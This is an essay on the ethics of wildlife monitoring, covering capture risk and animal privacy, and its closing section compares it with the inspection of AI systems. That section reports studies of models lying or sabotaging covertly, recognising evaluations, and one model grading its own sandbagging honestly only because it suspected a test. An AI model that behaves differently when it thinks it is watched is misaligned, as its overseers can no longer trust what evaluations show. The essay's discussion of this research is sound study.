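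The third approach has the same difficulty, since "a clear benefit to the animals" could mean the animals under study or others of their kind. Szydlowski and colleagues suggest that protecting an endangered population might be in an animal's own best interest, but this assumes what defenders of the species-benefit argument have to prove. They are more careful when they say that research should benefit the animals it studies in some way, and that researchers who can't provide a direct benefit should at least protect those animals. The four researchers worked with cats, sharks, captive elephants and small carnivores in the wildlife trade, so their proposals mainly concern observation and contact, not capture.

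Their comparison with critically ill patients is more useful in the deer's case. When a patient is too ill to consent and nobody can decide for them, research may go ahead in exceptional circumstances if the risk is minimal and the results could help other critically ill patients. Benefit to others in the same position can therefore be a reason to study someone without their agreement, but only if the risk is strictly limited.

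### The comparison with research on children

US federal rules on research with children set out this compromise in more detail. They normally require a parent's permission, and the child's assent if the child can give it. The risk they allow depends on who benefits. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.

| Study | What the rules allow | A similar wildlife study |
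|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Allowed, even without a direct benefit | Photographing deer from a trail |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit | The benefit must justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives | Collaring an elephant so that rangers can keep it away from danger |
| No direct benefit, but vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | At most a minor increase over minimal risk | Collaring deer to learn why their herd is shrinking |
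| Any other study of a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Needs federal approval, after expert advice and public comment | Risky research on a species close to extinction |

The third row is closest to the species-benefit argument. The deer share a problem with the rest of their herd, and the study might produce vital knowledge about it. The rules allow some burden for the sake of others with the same condition, but only a minor increase over minimal risk, however valuable the knowledge. A 2% risk of death far exceeds that limit. All the capture death rates from Scandinavia would also exceed it, including the 0.7% for moose.

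A 2% risk of death from capture would be well above minimal risk by the standards of a deer's life, even if that life is much more dangerous than a child's. If an adult deer has a 10% chance of dying in an ordinary year, spread evenly, the capture exposes it to about ten weeks' worth of that risk in one day. In 2004, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that reviewers measure minimal risk against the lives of average, healthy children. Under that standard, living somewhere dangerous does not make a child a suitable subject for dangerous research.

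Some tagging could meet the direct-benefit test. Hayward and colleagues mention vets who darted and sedated lions to remove parasites that were causing life-threatening wounds. The collars that may have protected wolverines from poachers in Norway could also qualify. A team would need good evidence of such an effect before relying on it, and would have to expect the same effect at its own study site.

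The comparison with children holds in an important respect. Neither a deer nor a small child can agree to take a risk for others, and in both cases the people who propose the study usually hope to gain from it and may overestimate its value without meaning to. A fixed limit on risk protects the subject even if the study doesn't produce the promised benefit, as often happens with tagging.

Many people think that a child's life matters more than a deer's and deserves stricter protection. A defender of animal rights could reply that the rules for research on children also protect newborn babies, who understand no more about research than a deer does. Someone who wants to treat them differently needs another reason, such as the child's longer future or place in a human community. These differences might justify a higher limit on risk for deer, but they don't show that there should be no limit.

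Leaving a subject out of a study can also have different consequences for a child and an animal. A healthy child usually goes home to food and medical care, whereas a deer may go back to the same road that is killing its herd. The difference is smaller for a child with an incurable disease, who may also need research to find a treatment, yet the limit still applies to that child.

The ordinary rules for research on children have no counterpart to extinction. Someone who values a species for its own sake has a reason to accept more risk when the last few animals are at stake, though Regan would not accept it. The closest equivalent is the rule in the fourth row of the table, which requires approval from outside the institution for a study that exceeds the normal risk limit. Wildlife agencies could similarly set a maximum risk for captures in ordinary projects and send any exception to independent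 experts.

Under the US rules, a child in state care who takes part in a study from either of the last two rows must also have an advocate with no connection to the research or to the organisation acting as guardian. The ten deer could have an advocate too. That person couldn't honestly claim that the collars were good for the deer, but could argue for catching fewer of them or for leaving them alone.

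## Do collars, cameras and drones invade animals' privacy?

A camera trap that a deer never notices doesn't frighten her, weigh her down or change where she goes. If the people who installed it have wronged her, it must be because of what they found out. Brett Mills, a lecturer in television studies, raised this possibility in 2010. He criticised the makers of a BBC wildlife series for never discussing whether they should film animals at all (Klein Käfer, Mills and Nagai, *Introduction to Animal Privacy*, 2026). Wlach quotes a newspaper columnist who called the idea "a load of guff". Philosophers and lawyers have since developed it into several arguments, some of which count against far more monitoring than others.

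### Privacy from whom, and about what

Kaehrle and colleagues treat privacy as a relation between an individual, a kind of information about that individual, and a party that might obtain it. The harder it is for the party to get the information, the more privacy the individual has from that party. An elephant whose collar reports her location to rangers has little privacy from them about where she is, but she may have a great deal from poachers. An animal can therefore have some privacy without complete secrecy, and it can lose privacy without noticing.

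| Device | Information | Who gains access | Who may still lack access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS collar on a deer | Where she goes, day and night | The research team | Hunters and the public, if the team keeps the data secure |
| Camera at a fox's den | When the mother comes and goes, and how she treats her young | Whoever sees the pictures | Anyone who doesn't know where the den is |
| Drone over a herd | How many animals there are and what they do during the flight | The pilot and anyone who watches the film | People who want to know where the herd is next week |

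On this definition, a loss of privacy isn't always bad. A vet who examines an injured deer learns a lot about her and may save her life. So anyone who objects to a collar on privacy grounds has to explain why researchers should not know where the animal goes.

It helps to separate the information a drone collects from the disturbance it causes. If its camera failed while it was flying over a herd, the drone would frighten the animals just as much, but the researchers would learn much less. Wlach distinguishes physical privacy, which concerns intrusion on an animal's body or space, from informational privacy, which concerns access to facts about the animal. He concentrates on informational privacy because physical intrusions are hard to discuss separately from the suffering they cause. Klein Käfer and colleagues add that people tend to think of privacy as not being seen, while many species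 would feel an intrusion more through sound, smell or vibration.

In *Here's Looking at You, Kid*, Langstone (2026) doubts that privacy has a single definition. She borrows a list of six overlapping ideas from the legal scholar Daniel Solove: being left alone, limiting others' access to oneself, secrecy, control over personal information, protection of one's individuality and dignity, and intimacy. A drone would fail to leave an animal alone even if its camera were broken, and a den camera might violate an animal's intimacy. The list covers more complaints than the Wisconsin definition, but Solove admits that parts of it are vague. The Wisconsin definition is easier for research teams to use because they only have to state who will learn what about which animal.

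### Pepper's case against hidden cameras

The philosopher Angie Pepper argues that people can violate an animal's privacy even if the animal never finds out. In *Glass Panels and Peepholes* (2020), she argues that the human right to privacy protects our interest in shaping different kinds of relationships by controlling how we present ourselves. A person may tell a doctor things that she would never tell her employer, for example. Pepper thinks many sentient animals share this interest and so have a right to privacy against humans.

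*Why it's Wrong to Spy on Animals*, an essay on the Justice Everywhere blog, argues that hidden cameras are a problem for "self-determining" animals, those that act intentionally to satisfy their desires and preferences. Such an animal can control how it presents itself only if it has true beliefs about who is there. A hidden camera gives it a false belief about who can see it, so it loses some control over its relationship with humans even though it feels no distress.

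This is most convincing for the robot animals in the BBC series *Spy in the Wild*. An animal that takes a robot for another animal has a false belief. It is less clear that a deer walking past a box on a tree has one, since she may have no belief about whether humans are watching. Pepper could reply that the deer would behave differently if she knew. She probably would, but a deer that runs from people may only be avoiding danger, without caring how she appears to them.

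Pepper thinks wildlife cameras may be permissible if they are necessary to protect the health and lives of individual animals and their communities, but that it is wrong to watch animals covertly for fun or education. She mentions a nest-box camera whose footage of blue tits had 41 million views within a month. By her standard, a camera grid that could show what is killing a herd might be permissible, but a study done purely out of curiosity probably would not be.

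Her view also conflicts with some of the usual animal welfare advice. Researchers use black flash and quiet cameras so that animals won't notice them, which makes the watching more covert. A visible camera would let a wary animal avoid it, but might also frighten it. If a team has a good reason to use cameras, avoiding fright seems more important, because there is much better evidence that fear harms deer than that deception does.

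### What animals hide, and from whom

Pepper's argument holds only if animals care about who observes them. Paci, Mancini and Nuseibeh (2022), in *The Case for Animal Privacy in the Design of Technologically Supported Environments*, looked for evidence of this in 22 papers published between 1966 and 2010. They searched three databases for papers that mentioned both animals and privacy, chose five, and followed citations to find the rest. They found nothing on reptiles or amphibians, and acknowledge that their keywords may have limited the range of species.

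The papers describe animals that control access to themselves by moving away or hiding, and animals that control what others can learn:

- Lionesses leave their group to give birth and return when the cubs are four to eight weeks old.
- Grey squirrels turn their backs on other squirrels while burying food.
- Western scrub-jays that other birds have watched hiding food move it once they are alone.
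- Male Atlantic mollies, a kind of fish, court a female they don't prefer when rivals can see them.
- Blackbirds sing quietly to a mate, so that their neighbours are less likely to hear.
- Lions stay silent when crossing another group's territory.

Paci and colleagues conclude that privacy matters to animals and that technology designers should consider it. The evidence shows that many animals respond to being watched or overheard, and the jays' behaviour is especially flexible. But nearly all the animals were hiding from predators, rivals or thieves of their own or another species. Hiding food from other jays doesn't show that a jay minds a biologist knowing where the food is.

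The evidence also suggests that many of these animals hide only when they have something to lose. Merriam's kangaroo rats stored seeds in the open until other animals stole some, and then chose places out of sight. Scrub-jays preferred shady hiding places when competitors were watching, but not when they were alone. Rhesus monkeys kept in pairs in laboratory cages came closest to showing a wish for seclusion. When researchers added a panel, the monkeys spent some time out of each other's sight and seemed to get along better, but this was a way of coping with a cage-mate rather than a human observer.

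Paci and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour may be unconscious or inherited. If the purpose of privacy is to keep animals safe, this doesn't matter, but it is a problem for Pepper's argument, which depends on what animals believe and intend.

### The 2025 exchange and the secure collar

In 2025, the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an exchange about whether hiding from danger counts as privacy. Coghlan and Cardilini would use the word only for cases where an animal avoids access "simply to avoid such access". If it hides only to escape pain or injury, they think its interest is in safety. Rubel, Kaehrle and Streiffer reply that people have the same kind of protective interests, and that these count as privacy. This account comes from Kaehrle and colleagues, who are on one side of the dispute.

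A case Wlach mentions supports their reply. New York City's health department refused to release the addresses of licensed pets' owners, partly because this could expose victims of domestic violence living at secret addresses. A woman who hides her address from a violent former partner does so for safety, yet few people would deny that her privacy is at stake. But if every animal that hides from danger is protecting its privacy, then a rabbit has a privacy interest against a fox, and it isn't clear what this adds to saying that the rabbit has an interest in staying alive.

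The two sides differ most over monitoring that does no other harm. Suppose an elephant wears a comfortable collar that sends her position to a conservation agency, and nobody else gets the data. On Coghlan and Cardilini's definition, the collar invades her privacy only if she wants, for its own sake, not to be located. No behavioural evidence suggests that an elephant objects to a computer record of her movements. Her interest in avoiding poachers concerns her safety, and the agency has not harmed that interest.

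The Wisconsin group thinks she has a genuine privacy interest in poachers not finding her, and that the secure collar leaves this interest largely intact. She has still lost privacy from the agency. Kaehrle and colleagues call privacy a derivative interest, meaning that it rests on more basic ones such as avoiding pain and death. They think people can have a general duty to respect privacy, even when harm is unlikely, because it generally protects those basic interests. The agency would then need a good reason to collect the data. Protecting elephants is such a reason, but drawing visitors to a website might not be.

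A general duty of this kind is easier to defend for humans. People can relax at home or speak freely to a doctor because they know that others will respect their privacy, but an elephant gets no such reassurance. Kaehrle and colleagues acknowledge that humans understand how others might store and use information about them, and that this arguably affects the scope and strength of animals' claims to privacy.

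The dispute matters less in practice than in theory. Both sides agree that digital technology affects these interests and that its designers should consider them. Someone who cares only about safety also has reason to ask why an agency needs the data, because data that are secure today may not stay secure. In Western Australia, officials with lawful access to a shark's tag detections used them in deciding to order its capture.

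### Wlach's legal argument and the unaware animal

Wlach wants the law to protect information about animals for the animals' sake, but he finds that the few existing restrictions mainly serve people. In California, vets generally can't disclose an animal's medical records unless the owner consents on the animal's behalf. Some US states make it a crime to film inside farms without the owner's permission, which makes cruelty harder to detect. In 2015, New Jersey's agriculture department refused to release a dolphin's autopsy results, citing an exemption for medical information. Wlach points out that a dead dolphin has no conceivable interest in its autopsy. Secrecy can therefore harm animals or do nothing for them, so a law would have to specify whose access it limits and why.

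Wlach still thinks privacy law is a useful model because it can deal with harms that are intangible or haven't happened yet. Some laws penalise companies that collect personal data without giving notice, even if nobody misuses the data. Massachusetts sets minimum security standards for businesses that hold residents' personal information, and Wlach imagines similar standards for the locations of endangered species. This approach suits the problem because a single breach could badly harm a rare species, even though documented misuse is uncommon. A legislature could adopt such standards without recognising a tiger as a legal person, since the duty would fall on whoever held the data.

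Preventing poaching is enough to justify that proposal. Wlach also wants to show that animals have privacy interests apart from their physical welfare. One objection is that an animal loses nothing if it doesn't know it is being watched. Asked about wildlife filming, a representative of the campaign group PETA said that if the animals weren't distressed, it was "no harm, no foul". Wlach replies that hardly anyone would say this about secretly filming a person in a private setting, even if the person never found out. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The privacy of the shrew* similarly compares David Attenborough's fibre-optic film of a platypus nest to a secret film of a human home birth.

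But people have more at stake in these cases. A woman secretly filmed giving birth could be humiliated if the film came out, and if such filming were allowed, nobody could feel at ease at home. A platypus can't be humiliated by a film, and allowing the filming wouldn't make other platypuses uneasy. The magazine The Philosopher compares a tagged giraffe to a shopper under surveillance in a mall, but the shopper, unlike the giraffe, can learn about the cameras and go elsewhere.

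A closer comparison is with people who can't understand that someone is watching them. Wlach notes that we take the privacy of infants and people with diminished capacity seriously, although they may lack an ordinary adult's sense of it. Most of us would object to a hidden camera in the bedroom of a woman with severe dementia, even if she could never know. We might object for the sake of her family or the person she used to be, and those reasons wouldn't apply to a camera in a platypus nest. But if we think the camera is disrespectful to her as she is now, we need to explain why filming a chimpanzee carrying her dead infant is not also disrespectful to the chimpanzee.

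The comparison gives some reason for restraint, particularly with intimate footage of animals that have complex social lives, but it doesn't show that an ordinary picture of a passing deer wrongs the deer. The objection also applies only if nobody can use the picture against the animal. An animal that never notices a camera at its den can still suffer if a collector learns where the den is.

### The duties of people who hold the data

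Kaehrle and colleagues apply their idea of special duties mainly to people who collect information about animals. They distinguish two sources of these duties:

- **Causal responsibility** comes from what someone has done. A team that collars an elephant creates a record that could help others to find her, so it has a duty to protect that record.
- **Role responsibility** comes from a position someone has taken on. The British Trust for Ornithology promises to keep data on sensitive species adequately confidential, and people who send it bird sightings can expect it to keep that promise.

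Someone who posts an owl's location has some causal responsibility for what follows. Kaehrle and colleagues think the organisation that runs the website arguably has more, because it spreads the report to many more people and influences what its users think is acceptable to share. They also suggest that a researcher who fails to protect an animal may wrong a community for whom it has spiritual, cultural or economic importance.

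A special duty can also affect which benefits an organisation may consider. Kaehrle and colleagues say that a group dedicated to protecting a fragile natural area should not treat a developer's profits as a reason to sacrifice it, though a city planner might reasonably consider those profits. In their elephant example, the agency restricts access to live locations because protecting the elephants outweighs the tourism benefits of letting the public find them. Scientists also have duties to their students and to the advancement of knowledge, so the special duty doesn't settle every case.

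Special duties can require people to collect data as well as withhold them. An agency that has taken responsibility for elephants may have to track them to keep them safe, so respecting their privacy can't simply mean leaving them alone. Paci and colleagues recognise a similar paradox. Researchers trying to protect animals' privacy may have to intrude on it by watching them to learn what kind of privacy they need.

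People can owe these duties to an individual animal even if its species isn't on a list. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reports that eBird's restrictions for sensitive species don't cover the snowy owls that visit the state. A crowd of photographers can still disturb these owls. Rubel and his co-authors want platforms like eBird to hide birds' precise locations.

### What privacy adds in practice

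Together, these arguments support four practical demands on monitoring projects. Ordinary concern for animals' welfare, including their safety from poachers, already supports much of what those demands require.

| Demand | What welfare already requires | What privacy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Take fewer GPS positions if this allows a lighter battery or avoids a recapture | Don't record sound or intimate behaviour that the study doesn't need, even if recording it is harmless |
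| Avoid dens | Keep cameras and visitors away if they could disturb the mother or expose her young | Have a good reason for a den camera even if the mother would never notice it |
| Limit access | Keep locations from people who might harm or disturb the animal | Limit who sees intimate footage, even if nobody could use it to find the animal |
| Delete | Remove records that could put animals at risk | Remove intimate footage once the project no longer needs it |

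Projects should limit access to animals' location data for their own staff as well as for outsiders, and animal welfare alone would justify this. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Privacy for Tigers* (2018) warns that the most serious poaching threats involve insiders, such as game guards who change sides and corrupt officials. A password shared by the whole field team would give little protection against them. A guard who needs to know that an elephant is approaching a village may not need a record of her movements for the past year.

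Paci and colleagues also suggest that drones could detect signs of unease in animals and retreat automatically. They draw on Mancini's proposal that research needs both proxy consent and the animal's willingness to engage. Retreating would respect an animal's objection, but a careful pilot should do that anyway. Hidden cameras are a harder case because an animal can't object to something it hasn't noticed. Paci and colleagues leave open how an animal's preferences could influence this kind of monitoring.

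Privacy and welfare are most likely to conflict over whether to delete data. If a team deletes old tracking data from deer, another team may have to catch and collar more deer to answer the next question. If the archive is secure, sparing those deer is a stronger reason to keep the data than any privacy interest is to delete it. Deleting footage from inside a den is easier to justify if no one expects to use it again, since this would do little harm to other animals. A team could decide what to keep before installing the camera, and may then find that it doesn't need to film the den at all.

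## Comparison with the inspection of AI systems

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also monitor their systems, mostly to find out whether they are safe to use. They don't have to capture a system to do this, and copying a record of its activity doesn't wound it. But if people can wrong some of these systems, inspecting them raises many of the same questions as collaring a deer. Several writers on AI borrow from the ethics of animal research. None of those discussed below directly compares AI inspection with wildlife monitoring, so the comparison here goes further than their arguments.

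### Internal activity, written reasoning and tests

The debate mostly concerns language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Researchers can record these numbers but must then work out what they represent.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers recorded a list of roughly 10,000 numbers from the middle of the model at each step. They trained a second network to re-express each list using only about 100 active features out of a possible 34 million. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote about the bridge constantly.

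Such readings are still rough. Just under half of the features seemed to have a clear meaning, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The bridge feature also responded to other bridges. Even a perfect list of active concepts would not show how the model combines them. For example, "Australia" and "hot" could both be active without the model representing Australia as hot.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read them. But Chalmers warns that these steps often misrepresent what happens inside the model and probably leave out a great deal.

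Researchers can also test how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the testing organisation Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI put models in situations where lying or sabotage would help them achieve a goal, without telling them to do either. Other researchers observe models without testing them. For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers left 13 AI agents (models that can take actions by themselves) on a simulated island for 30 hours each with no set objective. They then catalogued what the agents did, as biologists do with an unfamiliar species. Unlike biologists, they could also read the agents' reasoning in English.

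### Whether an AI system is a moral patient

Hardly anyone doubts that a deer can suffer, but experts disagree about whether any AI system could. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) saw little reason to think any existing system was conscious, but took the possibility seriously for future systems. They cite a team that drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from theories in neuroscience. The team found no system with more than a few of them, but thought developers could probably implement most of them with current techniques.

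That conclusion assumes that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this assumption and argues that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that consciousness may depend on patterns of electrical activity that ordinary computer hardware can't reproduce. Chalmers, by contrast, suggested in 2023 that there was at least a 25% chance that conscious successors to language models would exist within a decade.

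*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems now. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a review of 192 academic articles, which on the whole leaned somewhat towards the view that AI systems may deserve some moral standing in future. People who write about the subject may be unusually sympathetic to that view, so the review doesn't show what most experts think.

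Some experts quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) think that real goals or desires give a being welfare and moral standing. On that view, researchers could wrong an AI system that feels nothing by frustrating those goals or desires.

### Surveillance of a possible moral patient

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) begin by asking how people would judge common safety measures, including surveillance, constraint, deception and alteration, if the subject were a human or another moral patient. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between making AI safe for others and treating it well, but not that developers should stop inspecting their systems. They recommend looking for measures that serve both aims and preparing ways to handle the conflicts that remain.

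Bradley and Saad (2025) argue against surveillance in more detail in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts, usually without her knowledge, because it needs to know what she does when she thinks nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad compare this to a totalitarian state monitoring its citizens' thoughts. They add that the company can't justify the monitoring by reshaping Emma's mind until she would agree to it.

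The objection looks stronger in Emma's case than it would be for many other systems, because she has a human kind of mind and could understand what a permanent record of her thoughts is and resent it. Another system might be a moral patient as a deer is, able to suffer but indifferent to being watched. Philosophers disagree about whether surveillance alone wrongs the elephant with the comfortable collar, and the same question arises for such a system, though painful tests would be a more serious concern.

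A deer can't consent to being monitored, while a developer can train a model to consent every time, so the model's agreement is nearly worthless as evidence. Chalmers is more cautious than Bradley and Saad about the privacy of AI systems. He writes that few people think current systems have any right to privacy, but that recording the thoughts of a conscious, rational system might violate such a right. Developers would then have to weigh the violation against the harm that recording could prevent.

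*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) replies to the claim that safety and welfare are in tension. It argues that if AI systems have states that work like distress or contentment, those states will affect how the systems behave, whether or not anybody is morally obliged to care about them. Safety researchers therefore have their own reason to measure these states. This is a good reason for the two fields to work together, but it doesn't answer the objection to surveillance and, if anything, gives developers a reason to monitor more.

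### Inspection to protect others

A safety inspection of an AI system resembles the collar that warns Kenyan rangers when an elephant is heading for a farm. It mainly benefits the people whom the system might otherwise harm and the developer, which gets a product it can sell. The system could benefit too, if people give it more freedom after a good result. But a bad result could lead the developer to retrain or delete it, just as Australian officials ordered a shark's capture partly because of tag detections.

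Unlike people who monitor elephants, developers choose to create what they inspect. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers can hardly claim self-defence if they destroy her, because they knowingly created the danger. This argument is much weaker against inspection, which does far less harm than destruction. The makers have a particular duty to monitor a possible danger that they created. They would also owe Emma the gentlest inspection that works, for the same reason that a team owes a deer a collar that releases properly.

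Records of behaviour alone may not be enough for safety. Apollo Research explains that a model trained to stop deceiving people may have lost the tendency or learned to hide it, and that the two outcomes look identical from outside. Reading the model's internal activity or reasoning might help to tell them apart. This is a stronger reason to collect intrusive data than many animal tracking projects have, since a camera grid can often answer their question. It justifies looking for signs of deception, but not keeping a permanent record of everything the model represents.

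Inspecting an AI system can also expose the people who use it. Chalmers points out that recording a model's internal activity during use could affect the user's privacy, much as reading a private conversation would. A developer that stores a model's reasoning about a user's illness holds medical information about that user, just as a deer survey may hold pictures of someone collecting firewood. The developer therefore has good reason to limit access to these records and delete what it doesn't need, even if the model has no interests.

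### Inspection for the system's own sake

Researchers may also inspect an AI system to find out how it is faring, as some biologists hope to do with tagged animals. The system benefits directly only if somebody then treats it better. Otherwise the benefit goes to later systems, and the justification has the same form as the argument that tagging individual animals helps their species. Butlin and Lappas accept this kind of argument under strict conditions. They would allow researchers to build possibly conscious systems if the work contributes significantly to protecting future ones and the researchers take effective steps to minimise suffering.

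*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes a paradox in which finding out whether an AI system is conscious requires experiments that may harm it if it is. Existing schemes for protecting research subjects according to their moral status don't help, because they assume that researchers already know whether the subject is conscious. Biologists have a milder version of this problem. They may have to implant a heart monitor in a bear to learn whether drones frighten it, but they already know that bears can be frightened.

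Butlin and Lappas suggest using the three Rs of animal research to limit the harm. These principles could apply to studies such as *The Pain Axis* (2026), which examined how language models represent harm to themselves and strengthened or removed patterns of internal activity connected with pain.

| Principle | In research on AI systems |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Experiment on simpler systems where possible |
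| Reduction | Use the fewest test items that give adequate statistical power, and track runs to avoid needless repeats |
| Refinement | Use the weakest intervention that produces a measurable response, and avoid unnecessarily extreme scenarios |

Reduction is harder to apply to a model than to a herd of deer, because a biologist can count the deer but it isn't clear what counts as one subject in a model. A thousand short tests may involve a thousand subjects if each conversation is a separate subject, or burden the same subject a thousand times if the model is a single subject. The *Pain Axis* researchers decided against explaining the experiment to the models afterwards, partly because restarting the conversations could expose new instances of the model to the same harmful material.

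The least intrusive way to learn how a model is faring is to ask it, but its answer may reflect only its training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers may come to use readings of a model's internal activity as "lie detectors" for its reports about itself. Researchers would then need this intrusive data at least until they knew when to trust the model's answers. The paper advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from its results.

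Deciding who should see the findings is also difficult. Butlin and Lappas want researchers to share what they learn, but not the full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious, because others could copy it and mistreat the copies. They would limit those details to vetted experts and authorities. The same reasoning supports hiding the location of a rare lizard. *The Pain Axis*, by contrast, is open-source, to encourage other researchers to adopt standards that take AI welfare seriously. Openness lets outsiders check the work, but it could also help someone who wanted to induce pain-like states.

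Developers who inspect their own AI systems have a conflict of interest, much like a wildlife agency that wants tracking data. A company that found signs of distress in a profitable model might be tempted to train the model to stop showing them without addressing the cause. Butlin and Lappas recommend that independent experts audit how organisations assess their systems for consciousness.

### When a model recognises a test

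A tag can change the behaviour that a biologist wants to measure, just as an AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models acted covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules, before and after training meant to prevent this. They also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

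| Model | Covert actions, before and after | Mentions of being evaluated, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

The training seems to have worked well, but some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. In further experiments with o3, the researchers found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. Biologists seldom get such direct evidence of a tag effect, because they can't observe the same penguin in the same season both with a band and without one.

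The largest increase came from a separate experimental training run at OpenAI, which aimed to improve a model's abilities and included no safety training. The share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model. This was one run, and the figure counts only the times the model mentioned being evaluated. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or might more often mention a suspicion it already had. Models also often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

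A simple calculation shows how recognition could distort a result. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does:

**measured rate = 10% × (1 − share of tests recognised)**

If a model deceives 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, its measured rate of deception is 9.8% when it recognises 2.0% of tests and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. The model would appear to have improved by about a fifth, although it would be just as deceptive whenever it didn't suspect a test. Running more tests would not correct this error, just as banding more penguins would not remove the drag of the bands.

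Researchers could set aside the runs in which a model mentions being tested. Similarly, drone pilots could back off when animals become watchful. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) analysed seven missions in which 71.9% of the data were usable. The animals fled an average of 51 seconds after the first sign of watchfulness, so a warning could give the pilot time to respond. But a model may give no visible sign that it has recognised the test, and the runs that remain may not be typical.

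More realistic tests would give better data, but they would have to deceive the model more thoroughly. Bradley and Saad count mass deception as a separate wrong against Emma. Hidden wildlife cameras raise the same difficulty.

A band slows a penguin's swimming by creating drag, whereas a model may change its behaviour because of what it infers about the test. In one of Apollo Research's examples, o3 had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance and was told that exposing it would stop the model's release. It sometimes graded the record honestly only because it inferred that the situation was a test. Tag effects can make an animal look better or worse than it is, but recognising a test will tend to make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used for production models makes them more inclined to do whatever they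 believe their grader rewards.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The comparison is weakest on whether the subject can be harmed at all. A biologist who sees a bear's heart race can infer that the bear may feel distress, because its body and evolutionary history are much like ours. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) holds that this inference "collapses entirely" for artificial systems. A language model can describe pain fluently because people have written about pain, so its words are much poorer evidence of feeling than a deer's struggle in a net.

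*Alignment Is Not Enough* responds that moral consideration should not depend on verified inner states, since that requirement would exclude every current AI system. It proposes basing moral standing on relationships instead. But a relationship between people and a system doesn't show that inspection can make things worse for the system. The deer's claim against the team that catches her rests on the harm the capture does to her, and nobody yet knows whether a language model can be harmed in that sense.
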